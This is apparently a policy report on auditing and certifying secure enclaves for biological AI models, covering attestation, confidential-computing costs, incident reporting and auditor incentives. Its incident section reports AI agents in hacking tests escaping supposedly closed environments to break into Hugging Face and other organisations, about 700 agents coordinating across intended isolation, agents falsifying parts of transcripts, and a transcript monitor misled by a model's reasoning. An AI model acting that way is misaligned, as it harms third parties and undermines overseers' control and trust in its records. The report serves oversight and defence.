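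Schnabl and colleagues used attestation to run tests when a developer will not give an evaluator its model and the evaluator will not reveal the test questions in case the developer trains the model to pass. In their design, each side first checks that a protected machine is running the agreed software. The developer then sends the machine its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted test. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed record linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

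Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that received the score. A biosecurity expert could use the same method to measure how well the university's model predicts dangerous traits without receiving the weights. That would remove one of the developers' main objections to giving outside evaluators deeper access.

The prototype worked but was very slow. It ran a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model on a protected Amazon server without a GPU. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with the same model running on ordinary machines.

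| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected processor, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary GPU, full-precision model | 202 | $0.12 |

The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version, mostly because it ran without a GPU. Protection itself roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it required a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version using protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary computing. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the full-precision model.

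### What protection costs on current GPUs

Confidential computing hides data from administrators by encrypting a program's memory and isolating it from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's recent GPUs support this when paired with suitable Intel or AMD processors.

Asad and Grunseid ran language models on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing switched on and off (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a rented cloud machine with one older H100 (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026).

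| Task | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering queries, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | About 1.5% to 3% |
| Answering queries, standard software | One B200 | About 35% to 39% |
| Training | Eight B200s | About 10% to 13%, and 24% in one low-precision run |
| Answering queries | One H100 | 15% and 17.5% lower output for two models |

Wang and colleagues report H100 losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table shows losses as a percentage of the normal speed, as most readers would expect.

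The B200 results show that software settings can matter more than the hardware. Asad and Grunseid removed most of the single-GPU penalty by changing how the software passed work and results between the processor and the GPU. A university without an engineer who can make such changes may lose a third of its capacity. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in reporting a small penalty, although NVIDIA also claims up to 98% of normal speed. Neither study tested whether the protection resists attack. Wang and colleagues had also switched off Secure Boot, which blocks unauthorised software at startup.

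These were all language models, and a genome model may behave differently, particularly if it reads long stretches of DNA. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the penalty rose from 9% to 14.5% as the input grew from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000. With another model, divided differently among the GPUs, it fell from 11% to 2%. The university would have to measure the penalty on its own model before planning capacity.

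The example enclave would fit on a B200, which has 183 gigabytes of memory available. Its 80 gigabytes of weights would fill an H100's memory, leaving no room for the calculations. NVIDIA supports protected work across up to eight B200s, with encrypted links between them. *Attestable Audits* reported in 2025 that protected computing could not use several GPUs at once, but this is no longer true. NVIDIA's eight-GPU mode for the older H100 and H200 leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted.

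Training a large genome model from scratch is harder if it takes more than one such server. Asad and Grunseid explain that, on their equipment, protection blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, so the data takes a slower path through the main processors. They did not measure the slowdown. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that protects 72 GPUs together. NVIDIA announced it at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat. NVIDIA claims it runs at close to normal speed, but buyers should wait for independent tests.

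### When the operator owns the building

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of major chips, including some from Intel and AMD. The two companies replied that they had not designed the protections to resist physical attacks of this kind. That answer is reasonable for a bank renting computers in a guarded data centre, where the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its customers. It is less reassuring for a funder checking a university's claims, because the university has physical access to the servers.

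Birkholz and colleagues note that owners often trust machines on their own premises more than machines elsewhere, since physical possession makes several attacks possible. For the same reason, an outsider checking an operator has grounds to trust machines on the operator's premises less. An attacker who extracts a chip's private key can sign a report that the server is running approved software, regardless of what it is running, and the verifier will accept it.

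Attestation is still good evidence that nobody has tampered with the enclave remotely, whether a hacker on another continent or an administrator who can log in but cannot enter the server room. It is weaker evidence against tampering by a technician who can spend a night alone with the machine. Few universities would attack their own chips, but this weakness matters because attestation is meant to work without the funder having to trust everyone at the university.

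She can reduce the risk by rejecting reports from unknown chips. When the university installs the enclave, the assessor can record each chip's public key, and the verifier can reject reports signed with any other key. A thief could not then impersonate one of the university's servers with a key from a chip bought elsewhere. Apple similarly keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in its system.

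Apple also assumes that a sophisticated attacker may get physical access to its servers. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and activating a switch that detects tampering. Its teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. A university could afford a simpler version, in which the assessor photographs the inside of each server, seals the case with numbered seals and checks them on every visit.

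Another option is to put the servers in a data centre that the university does not own. A dishonest technician at the university would then need help from someone at the data centre. But the assessor may lose physical access to the machines, so the funder would depend more on the data centre's guards and on the chip makers.

### Data hidden from inspectors

Bloomfield and colleagues list confidential computing for their upper data levels but call durable masking of data during research an unsolved problem. This is presumably partly because encrypted memory hides data from the people who run the machine, but the approved program still has to show researchers their results. Bloomfield and colleagues add that academics lack broad access to the hardware and face extra costs in fitting it into their systems. Researchers can now rent protected GPUs in the cloud, so access is probably the easier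 of these problems to solve.

Hiding data from administrators can also hide it from inspectors. An assessor who logs in to the host machine to look for a second copy of the weights sees the same encrypted memory as an administrator. NVIDIA's GPUs also disable detailed performance monitoring while protection is on, because the measurements could reveal what the program is doing.

Apple's server design would be a poor template for an enclave's records. Apple has removed remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging from its servers, and it deletes each request after answering it. This protects someone who asks their phone about a medical problem, but an investigator would need logs and saved requests to find out whether a scientist spent March asking a genome model about immune evasion.

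The university can keep those records without letting its administrators read them. The approved software could encrypt each log entry with the assessor's public key, so that administrators can store and back up the log but only the assessor can read it. The software could also include an inspection function that lists every file in protected storage and runs only when both the assessor and an administrator approve. A thief might try to misuse this function, so it should be as limited as possible, and other experts should review its code.

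The university needs to include these functions before the assessor approves the software. If it adds one later, the measurement will change, and the servers will fail the funder's daily checks until the assessor has reviewed the new version.

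## Incident records and what they reveal about containment claims

Investigating a leak can show that a containment claim was false at a particular time and place. In 2026, two AI companies learned that test environments they had believed to be closed were not. The models inside were general-purpose rather than biological, but the companies had relied on much the same claim as the university in the example, that nothing inside could get out except by approved routes.

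Both companies were testing how well their models could hack. In such a test, the model runs as an agent, meaning it plans and acts on a computer by itself. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability, so they depend on the closed environment to prevent harm.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged one of the company's tests. The two companies compared stolen passwords and keys on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

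OpenAI had received several earlier warnings:

- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July.** Staff investigating a failed internal service found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and made repairs.
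- **7 July.** The tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

The software raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but the people who read the alert misjudged it. An assessor who measured only how quickly the alert arrived would have recorded a pass. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI also let three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that a second assumption had failed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

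The agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. A hash chain would not expose entries like these, so investigators need a second record from a system the intruder could not reach, such as the network equipment.

The investigation had limits that a relying party should know about. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident or whether its planned repairs would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that they disclose any removal important to their conclusions.

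### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests built by an outside firm, Irregular. Each model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected, and neither company had noticed. In the most serious case, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

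Anthropic began its search on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished.

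The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had an AI model review the 9.2 million that search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

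Anthropic changed its explanation as well as its count. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed. A funder who receives an incident report within days of a leak should therefore treat the causes it gives as provisional and ask for a later version.

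### UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 volunteers and shares it with approved researchers. Until late 2024, researchers could download the data to their own systems, according to Arab 48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026). Some later published files by accident on GitHub, a code-sharing website, when they posted their analysis code.

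GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* summarises the Guardian's investigation of these leaks. One file listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's permission, journalists found a matching record using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal notices between July and December 2025, and hundreds of code repositories were taken down, but some of the data survived in archives and other copies. UK Biobank said it had no evidence that anyone had identified a participant from the data.

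A more deliberate leak followed, in which sellers advertised UK Biobank data on Chinese shopping sites owned by Alibaba, according to Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (23 April 2026). At least one of the three listings appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data did not include names or addresses, and Alibaba believed that nobody had bought it before the listings came down. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that, according to UK Biobank's chief executive, the charity had originally released the data to researchers at three academic institutions.

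UK Biobank banned the institutions, suspended access to its platform, referred itself to the data protection regulator and began a forensic investigation. The government asked the charity to keep access closed until it had a technical way to stop users downloading data "in this way again". UK Biobank had moved researchers onto a central platform without fully preventing them from taking data out, a weakness it shared with the All of Us workbench.

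The bans may deter other researchers, and a technical block should make the next theft harder, but whoever placed the advertisements may still have the files.

### How long the operators took to find out

| Case | What the operator had claimed or assumed | When the breach happened | Who found it | When the operator knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents could not reach the open internet or one another | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 20 July, 9 days after it began | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
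| Anthropic, first three | The test machines had no internet access | From April | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | 24 July, about three months after the earliest | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | The same | January | Anthropic, gathering transcripts for METR | August, about seven months later | September |
| UK Biobank listings | Only approved researchers would hold the data | Not established by 23 April | UK Biobank, which found the advertisements | Mid-April | 23 April |

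The date an operator "knew" of an incident is open to argument. OpenAI's security leaders learned of the link with Hugging Face on 20 July, but one of its teams had seen agents on the internet about eight weeks earlier. An operator that counts from the day its managers understood the problem will report a shorter delay than one that counts from the first alert, so incident reports should give both dates.

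All three delays that can be calculated are longer than the four days a thief would need to smuggle out the university's adapter.

UK Biobank also had the advantage that the sellers advertised. Someone who stole the adapter for private use would have no reason to list it on a shopping site, so the university would have to find the theft in its own records. Anthropic found its incidents that way, but only after another company's announcement prompted it to look.

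### Which checks would have caught the failures

The simplest test in an assessor's plan, trying to contact an outside server from each test machine before the first run, would probably have exposed the fault in Anthropic's environments. Anthropic says that careful checks of every internet path, and live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Instead, staff at both companies relied on a sentence in the instructions that nobody had checked.

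Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants that configuration verified before every hacking test. It also wants outside testers to ask the model to look for a way out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second closed environment. During the test, a monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

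At OpenAI, a check on the direct internet connection would have found it blocked as intended. Testers would also have had to look for indirect routes, and staff would have needed a stricter rule about alerts. OpenAI says it is adding a second, independent layer of network isolation and automated tests of its boundaries. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule could have stopped the test on 27 June, when staff correctly identified what was happening but let it continue.

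OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The company expanded that monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like, which weakens the estimate as evidence. Anthropic replayed its incidents to several monitors and reported that one kind, which reviews transcripts after a run, would have missed the incident involving its Mythos 5 model. That monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. An operator that reports a failure like this gives a funder more reason to believe its other results.

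The evidence for these changes is still the companies' own descriptions of their controls. A funder should give those descriptions about the same weight as a university's declaration until an outsider has tested the controls.

The two cases also differ in how directly they apply to an enclave for a biological model. A genome model predicts DNA and does not try to access the internet, so OpenAI's experience is relevant mainly if researchers bring AI agents into the enclave. Anthropic's applies directly, because a human thief could use a connection left open by mistake.

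### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

Nobody knows what share of enclaves leak each year, because the number of leaks and the number of enclaves are both unknown. There is no register of enclaves for biological models, and a leak becomes known only if somebody notices and reports it.

Ranking operators by the number of breaches they report can even put them in the wrong order. Suppose one operator has ten breaches in a year and notices one, while another has three and notices all of them. If both report honestly, the second looks three times as bad as the first.

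Anthropic knew how many test runs its first search covered, so a rate can be calculated. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate measures how often models used an open connection to attack someone, not how often connections were open. A model that solved its task without going online would leave a clean transcript even if its machine had the same fault. Similarly, the university could have a year without incidents because nobody had tried the open route.

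Regulators' records also leave out incidents that organisations investigate but do not report. NHS trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals, investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data after 2021 but referred only 409, or 14%, to the data protection regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026). Many of the other cases may have been minor, and British law does not require organisations to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, so the gap does not prove that the trusts hid anything. The trusts also monitored access in different ways, so differences between their totals would partly reflect how hard each had looked for breaches.

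Public registers have the same gaps. The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news reports. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three organisations and dates the events from April to July. This matched what Anthropic had said by then, but it left out the January incident, which had already happened.

Incident records are much more useful for refuting containment claims than for supporting them. One confirmed leak disproves the claim that "no test machine can reach the internet". A year with no reports could mean that the enclave was secure, but it could also mean that the operator missed a leak or concealed one.

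### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

US laboratories that hold select agents must by law notify the government immediately after discovering a theft, loss or release, and send a written form within seven days. They must report a loss even if they later find the missing material. They must also report a release if it exposes a worker or gets past the primary barrier, such as a safety cabinet, without waiting to see whether anything escapes from the building.

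OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, largely decided for themselves what to publish and when. Both published more than many companies would have, but investigators who depend on that goodwill have to be careful not to lose it. Wijk and colleagues write that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should require outside investigations of incidents above a certain severity, with the access and independence that US transport accident investigators have.

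METR has also called for independent root cause investigations that cover which safeguards were active and whether the planned repairs would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the incident period, which improves on the six days at OpenAI.

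The main benefit of a reporting duty for enclaves would be to warn other operators. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records two days later, and Anthropic then found the fourth incident while preparing for METR's investigation. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might still not know about any of the incidents. Universities that use the same storage software would have an equally good reason to hear about each other's leaks.

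The rule about primary barriers is also worth copying. If operators had to report only confirmed thefts, OpenAI's equivalent of a first report would have come in July, but a duty to report any unapproved outside connection would have applied in May. For the university, reportable events could include a forbidden file that passed the output check, a copy of the weights found on an unlisted machine, a login by someone who had lost approval, and a gap in the logs. The operator would report these even if it believed nothing had left the enclave.

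An earlier report would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In early July, the leaders responsible for OpenAI's incident response did not understand how significant the agents' communication was, and people cannot report a problem they have not recognised. Clear reporting triggers would help, because technicians can see that a machine has contacted an outside address even if they don't understand why.

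A duty to report can also discourage operators from looking for leaks, because an enclave that keeps poor logs will have little to report. Operators may also report late, as Texas A&M did when it reported an infected researcher a year after it was legally required to. Regulators can reduce these problems by penalising concealment more heavily than leaks and by requiring an annual return from every enclave, including those with no incidents. The return should state which records the operator searched and how. It would also give the regulator a count of enclaves, though not of undetected leaks.

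An assessor could also test the reporting by removing the marked dummy adapter from the enclave during a red-team audit, telling only one or two managers, and waiting for the incident report. If the report arrives within the deadline and describes what she took, the operator's record of years without incidents becomes more believable. If no report has arrived after a month, the funder has learned that the absence of earlier reports was little evidence that no incidents had occurred.

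## Who certifies, who pays and what a certificate should say

All the tests described so far depend on the assessor reporting what she finds. If the university chooses and pays her, she has a reason to be lenient, because she may lose next year's contract if her report is harsh. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. A licensed audit firm visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose the firm and paid it. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm that filed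 false reports could lose its licence.

Nobody trusted the audit reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably reporting readings they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

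1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

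The researchers also had engineers check some factories that had stayed in the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the factory was within the legal limit. The worst results were for particulates (soot and dust). According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the particulate limit, when 59% did.

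The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because factories with small violations had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over the limit. An accurate report on an enclave will likewise change little if the funder never withholds money because of it.

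Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking statewide in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

### What may not carry over to computer security

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows which one had the largest effect. They argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody rechecked her work. Even with rechecks, she could still profit from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not randomly assigned. A funder who adopts only the cheapest part should not expect the same results.

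Enclave inspections are harder to recheck than drain samples. Two engineers who sample the same drain in the same fortnight should get similar readings, so an auditor whose readings are always lower is probably cheating. Two red teams, however, can honestly find different flaws. A second assessor could still repeat the scripted tests, such as those with marked files, revoked accounts and seeded log entries. If she rechecks a random fifth of the results and the first assessor invented ten, she has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one invented result.

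To reward accuracy, the funder could base part of an assessor's fee on how many deliberately planted flaws she finds. Paying her by the number of faults she reports would lead her to pad the list with trivial ones.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three firms can examine an enclave for a biological model, random assignment will not prevent a firm from returning to the same university soon. Each new firm must also learn the enclave from scratch, and each change of firm gives more people the enclave's network diagrams. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. Three years might be a reasonable compromise, provided someone else does the rechecks.

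### Who pays and who chooses

Evidence from supply chains suggests that who pays for an audit affects its findings, even when the auditors all work for the same company. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories that made goods such as clothes and toys for foreign brands. The auditors checked working hours, wages, child labour and safety. In audits of the same factory, they reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

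Audit teams also recorded 4% fewer violations if a member had visited the factory before, and more if members had taken more training courses. The study did not assign payers at random, and Short and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences could explain part of the result. They also had no independent measure of each factory's actual number of violations.

Payment had a much smaller effect here than the reform did in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually could not shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. A funder that cannot afford to pay for assessments could still get much of the benefit by selecting the assessor and having the university pay.

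Short and Toffel's review of research on private auditors, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, finds that auditors are also more lenient when they hope to sell the client other services and when they face more competition. A larger market may therefore not produce better assessors, since firms may compete to please clients.

### Three existing schemes for enclaves

Britain already accredits some enclaves by law. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets researchers use linked data from public authorities, but only through organisations that the UK Statistics Authority has accredited. Under the Authority's *Digital Economy Act Processor Accreditation Guidance* (2022), applicants submit a pack of evidence and undergo an audit that includes a site visit. The Authority says assessors check security using the controls in ISO 27001 and separately assess "capability", which covers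 how mature the organisation's data practices are.

The UK Data Service (2025), which has held this accreditation since 2020, reports annual reviews and a full reassessment every five years. Its 2025 reassessment took from January to March, and the next annual review was due to cover selected controls.

Accredited organisations must agree to appear on a public register, which helps anyone relying on the accreditation. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments* lists what each organisation may do, when its accreditation ends and the outcome of its latest review. But a reader cannot tell from an outcome such as "capable" whether anyone tried to smuggle out a file, or how many times.

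The Statistics Authority also has a conflict of interest, because its executive office, the Office for National Statistics, runs one of the environments it accredits. A Research Accreditation Panel oversees accreditation decisions, which should help, but the arrangement resembles Pirbright, where a ministry inspected laboratories it depended on.

SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, is a specification that British universities and research institutes published in 2023. Its requirements cover governance, computing, data management and supporting services, and each is mandatory, recommended or optional. SATRE is useful for designing an enclave or preparing for an assessment, but operators score themselves against it, so a SATRE score has the same weaknesses as the NIH declarations.

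The European Health Data Space is an EU law, in force since March 2025, that will let researchers apply to use health data from across the Union. They will have to work in "secure processing environments", which must limit access to named people and keep logs for at least a year. National health data access bodies must ensure that these environments are audited regularly, including by third parties, and must correct any faults. The law does not fix the interval between audits. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the detailed technical requirements, and most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029.

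| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Digital Economy Act | UK Statistics Authority | ISO 27001 security controls and data practices, with a site visit | Selected controls yearly, everything every five years |
| SATRE | The operator | Its own compliance with the specification | When the operator chooses |
| European Health Data Space | National health data access bodies and third-party auditors | Access limits, logs and security measures | "Regular" audits |

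The European law comes closest to covering the example enclave, because the data it opens to researchers includes data on pathogens that affect human health. But its download rule, which lets researchers take out only non-personal data, is meant to protect patients. A viral genome, or a model trained on viral genomes, may contain no personal data. An output checker who applied only that rule could correctly conclude that the university's adapter reveals nothing about any patient, and release it.

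All three schemes have this limitation. An operator could reuse their rules on access, logging and site visits, but somebody would have to add the biological checks and a test of whether model weights can be taken out of the enclave, and schedule tests much more often.

### The AI Assurance Levels

A funder comparing two enclaves also needs to know how thorough each assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. The levels grade the audit, not the company, so a badly run company could undergo an AAL-3 audit and receive a highly critical report.

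| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, past incidents, interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving her |
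| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | The full model, all relevant staff and any system she wants to examine | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The hardware supply chain is sound, and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

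The levels differ mainly in how much deception an auditor could detect. At AAL-1, she can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between policies and documents, but not intentional concealment. At AAL-2, she gathers her own evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. This lets her catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, though a company that ran a secret second system could still fool her.

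At AAL-3, the auditor monitors continuously and can investigate any suspicion, so she should detect most concealment. Several accredited auditors take part, and an oversight body can inspect their work. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams check each other's conclusions, attack the monitoring equipment and take some hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

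Only AAL-1 was available in January 2026, when the paper was written. Its co-authors expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Several of the many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products, so they may benefit if companies buy more audits.

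### Where the example enclave would fall

A signed declaration from the university would fall below the lowest level of this scale, because no outsider would have checked anything. A two-week assessment, in which an assessor reads documents, interviews staff and runs the scripted tests, would be roughly AAL-1. Adding a site inspection, a red-team audit, sampled logs and several months of nightly tests whose results go directly to the assessor would raise it to about AAL-2.

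The enclave also has remote attestation and hash-chained logs, which are among the tools for AAL-4. The assessment is still not AAL-4, because the university owns the building and could attack its own chips, and because only one team has examined the enclave. An operator that advertised "AAL-4 technology" would be describing a component in a way that encourages readers to think the whole enclave had been assessed at AAL-4.

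AAL-3 is probably more achievable for a university enclave than for a large AI company, because the assessor would have four servers and a few dozen people to watch rather than thousands of employees and many training runs. But AAL-3 also lets her examine any area of concern. A second copy of the weights would most likely be outside the enclave, on the university's general computing cluster or in a professor's office, and the university may object to her searching there.

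The levels also measure only whether the company could deceive its auditor, but the university is more likely to be the victim of a theft than to commit one. A dishonest administrator could deceive both the university and the assessor. An AAL-2 assessment that included a hard test of defences against insiders might therefore be more useful to a funder than an AAL-3 assessment that concentrated on the institution's honesty. The certificate should state the assurance level and, separately, the kind of adversary the testers imitated.

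### Inspectors, licensed auditors or a board

Unlike other certifiers, government inspectors can enter without the university's consent, compel it to produce records and shut down the enclave. They don't depend on the university to rehire them, and intelligence agencies can tell them which thieves to worry about. Taxpayers could fund the inspections because the system is meant to prevent pandemics, and a small laboratory would then pay little or nothing.

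The main problem is finding inspectors who understand networks, protected chips and genome models, because technology companies pay such people far more than governments do. An inspectorate for perhaps a dozen enclaves would also be so small that two resignations could halve it. Its independence would depend on which agency housed it, since an agency that funds the research has reasons to keep the enclaves open.

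*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes that the government define safety outcomes, federal bodies such as NIST supply technical standards, and licensed private auditors check compliance. The proposal concerns safeguards in frontier models, but the same arrangement could cover enclaves. Private firms can pay competitive salaries, hire quickly, share specialists across many clients and bring in subcontractors for the biology.

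The private auditors in Gujarat's original system were licensed and faced severe penalties, but they still produced false reports. The Delve affair raised similar worries about auditors in computer security. Licensing will do little unless someone other than the audited organization chooses the auditors and rechecks their work. Cost is also a problem, because even the low end of Brundage and colleagues' cost range for AAL-1 could exceed a small laboratory's entire computing budget. An enclave is much simpler than an AI company and should cost less to examine, but nobody seems to have published a price.

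Bloomfield and colleagues want their Pathogen Data Board to be independent, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. They do not want the organizations that fund scientists to enforce the rules, so they would not leave everything to NIH. The rules would bind private companies as well as government grantees. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Currently, applicants to NIH's data-access committees can wait months and have little recourse if refused.

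Such a board would be good at deciding what an enclave must achieve, because that depends on biology as much as on computing. But Congress would have to create it, and Bloomfield and colleagues don't propose giving it staff to test firewalls. They suggest that NIH could write a first version of the rules if Congress does not act, which would bring back the funder's conflict of interest, at least for a while.

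Public and private bodies could divide these roles. The board could set the required claims, license private assessors, assign one to each enclave and pay them from a pool. A levy on research grants could fund the pool, so that a laboratory's bill would not depend on what its assessor found. A small team of government inspectors could recheck a fifth of the results and handle serious violations. This arrangement would need fewer public employees than a full inspectorate and would copy most of what worked in Gujarat.

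Small laboratories would save more by sharing an enclave. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that usage fees could support the research environment they want Congress to fund. If an examination cost $600,000 and 30 laboratories shared the platform, each would pay $20,000. A shared platform would also need fewer assessors. But one flaw could expose every model on it, so it should have a tougher red team than any single laboratory could afford.

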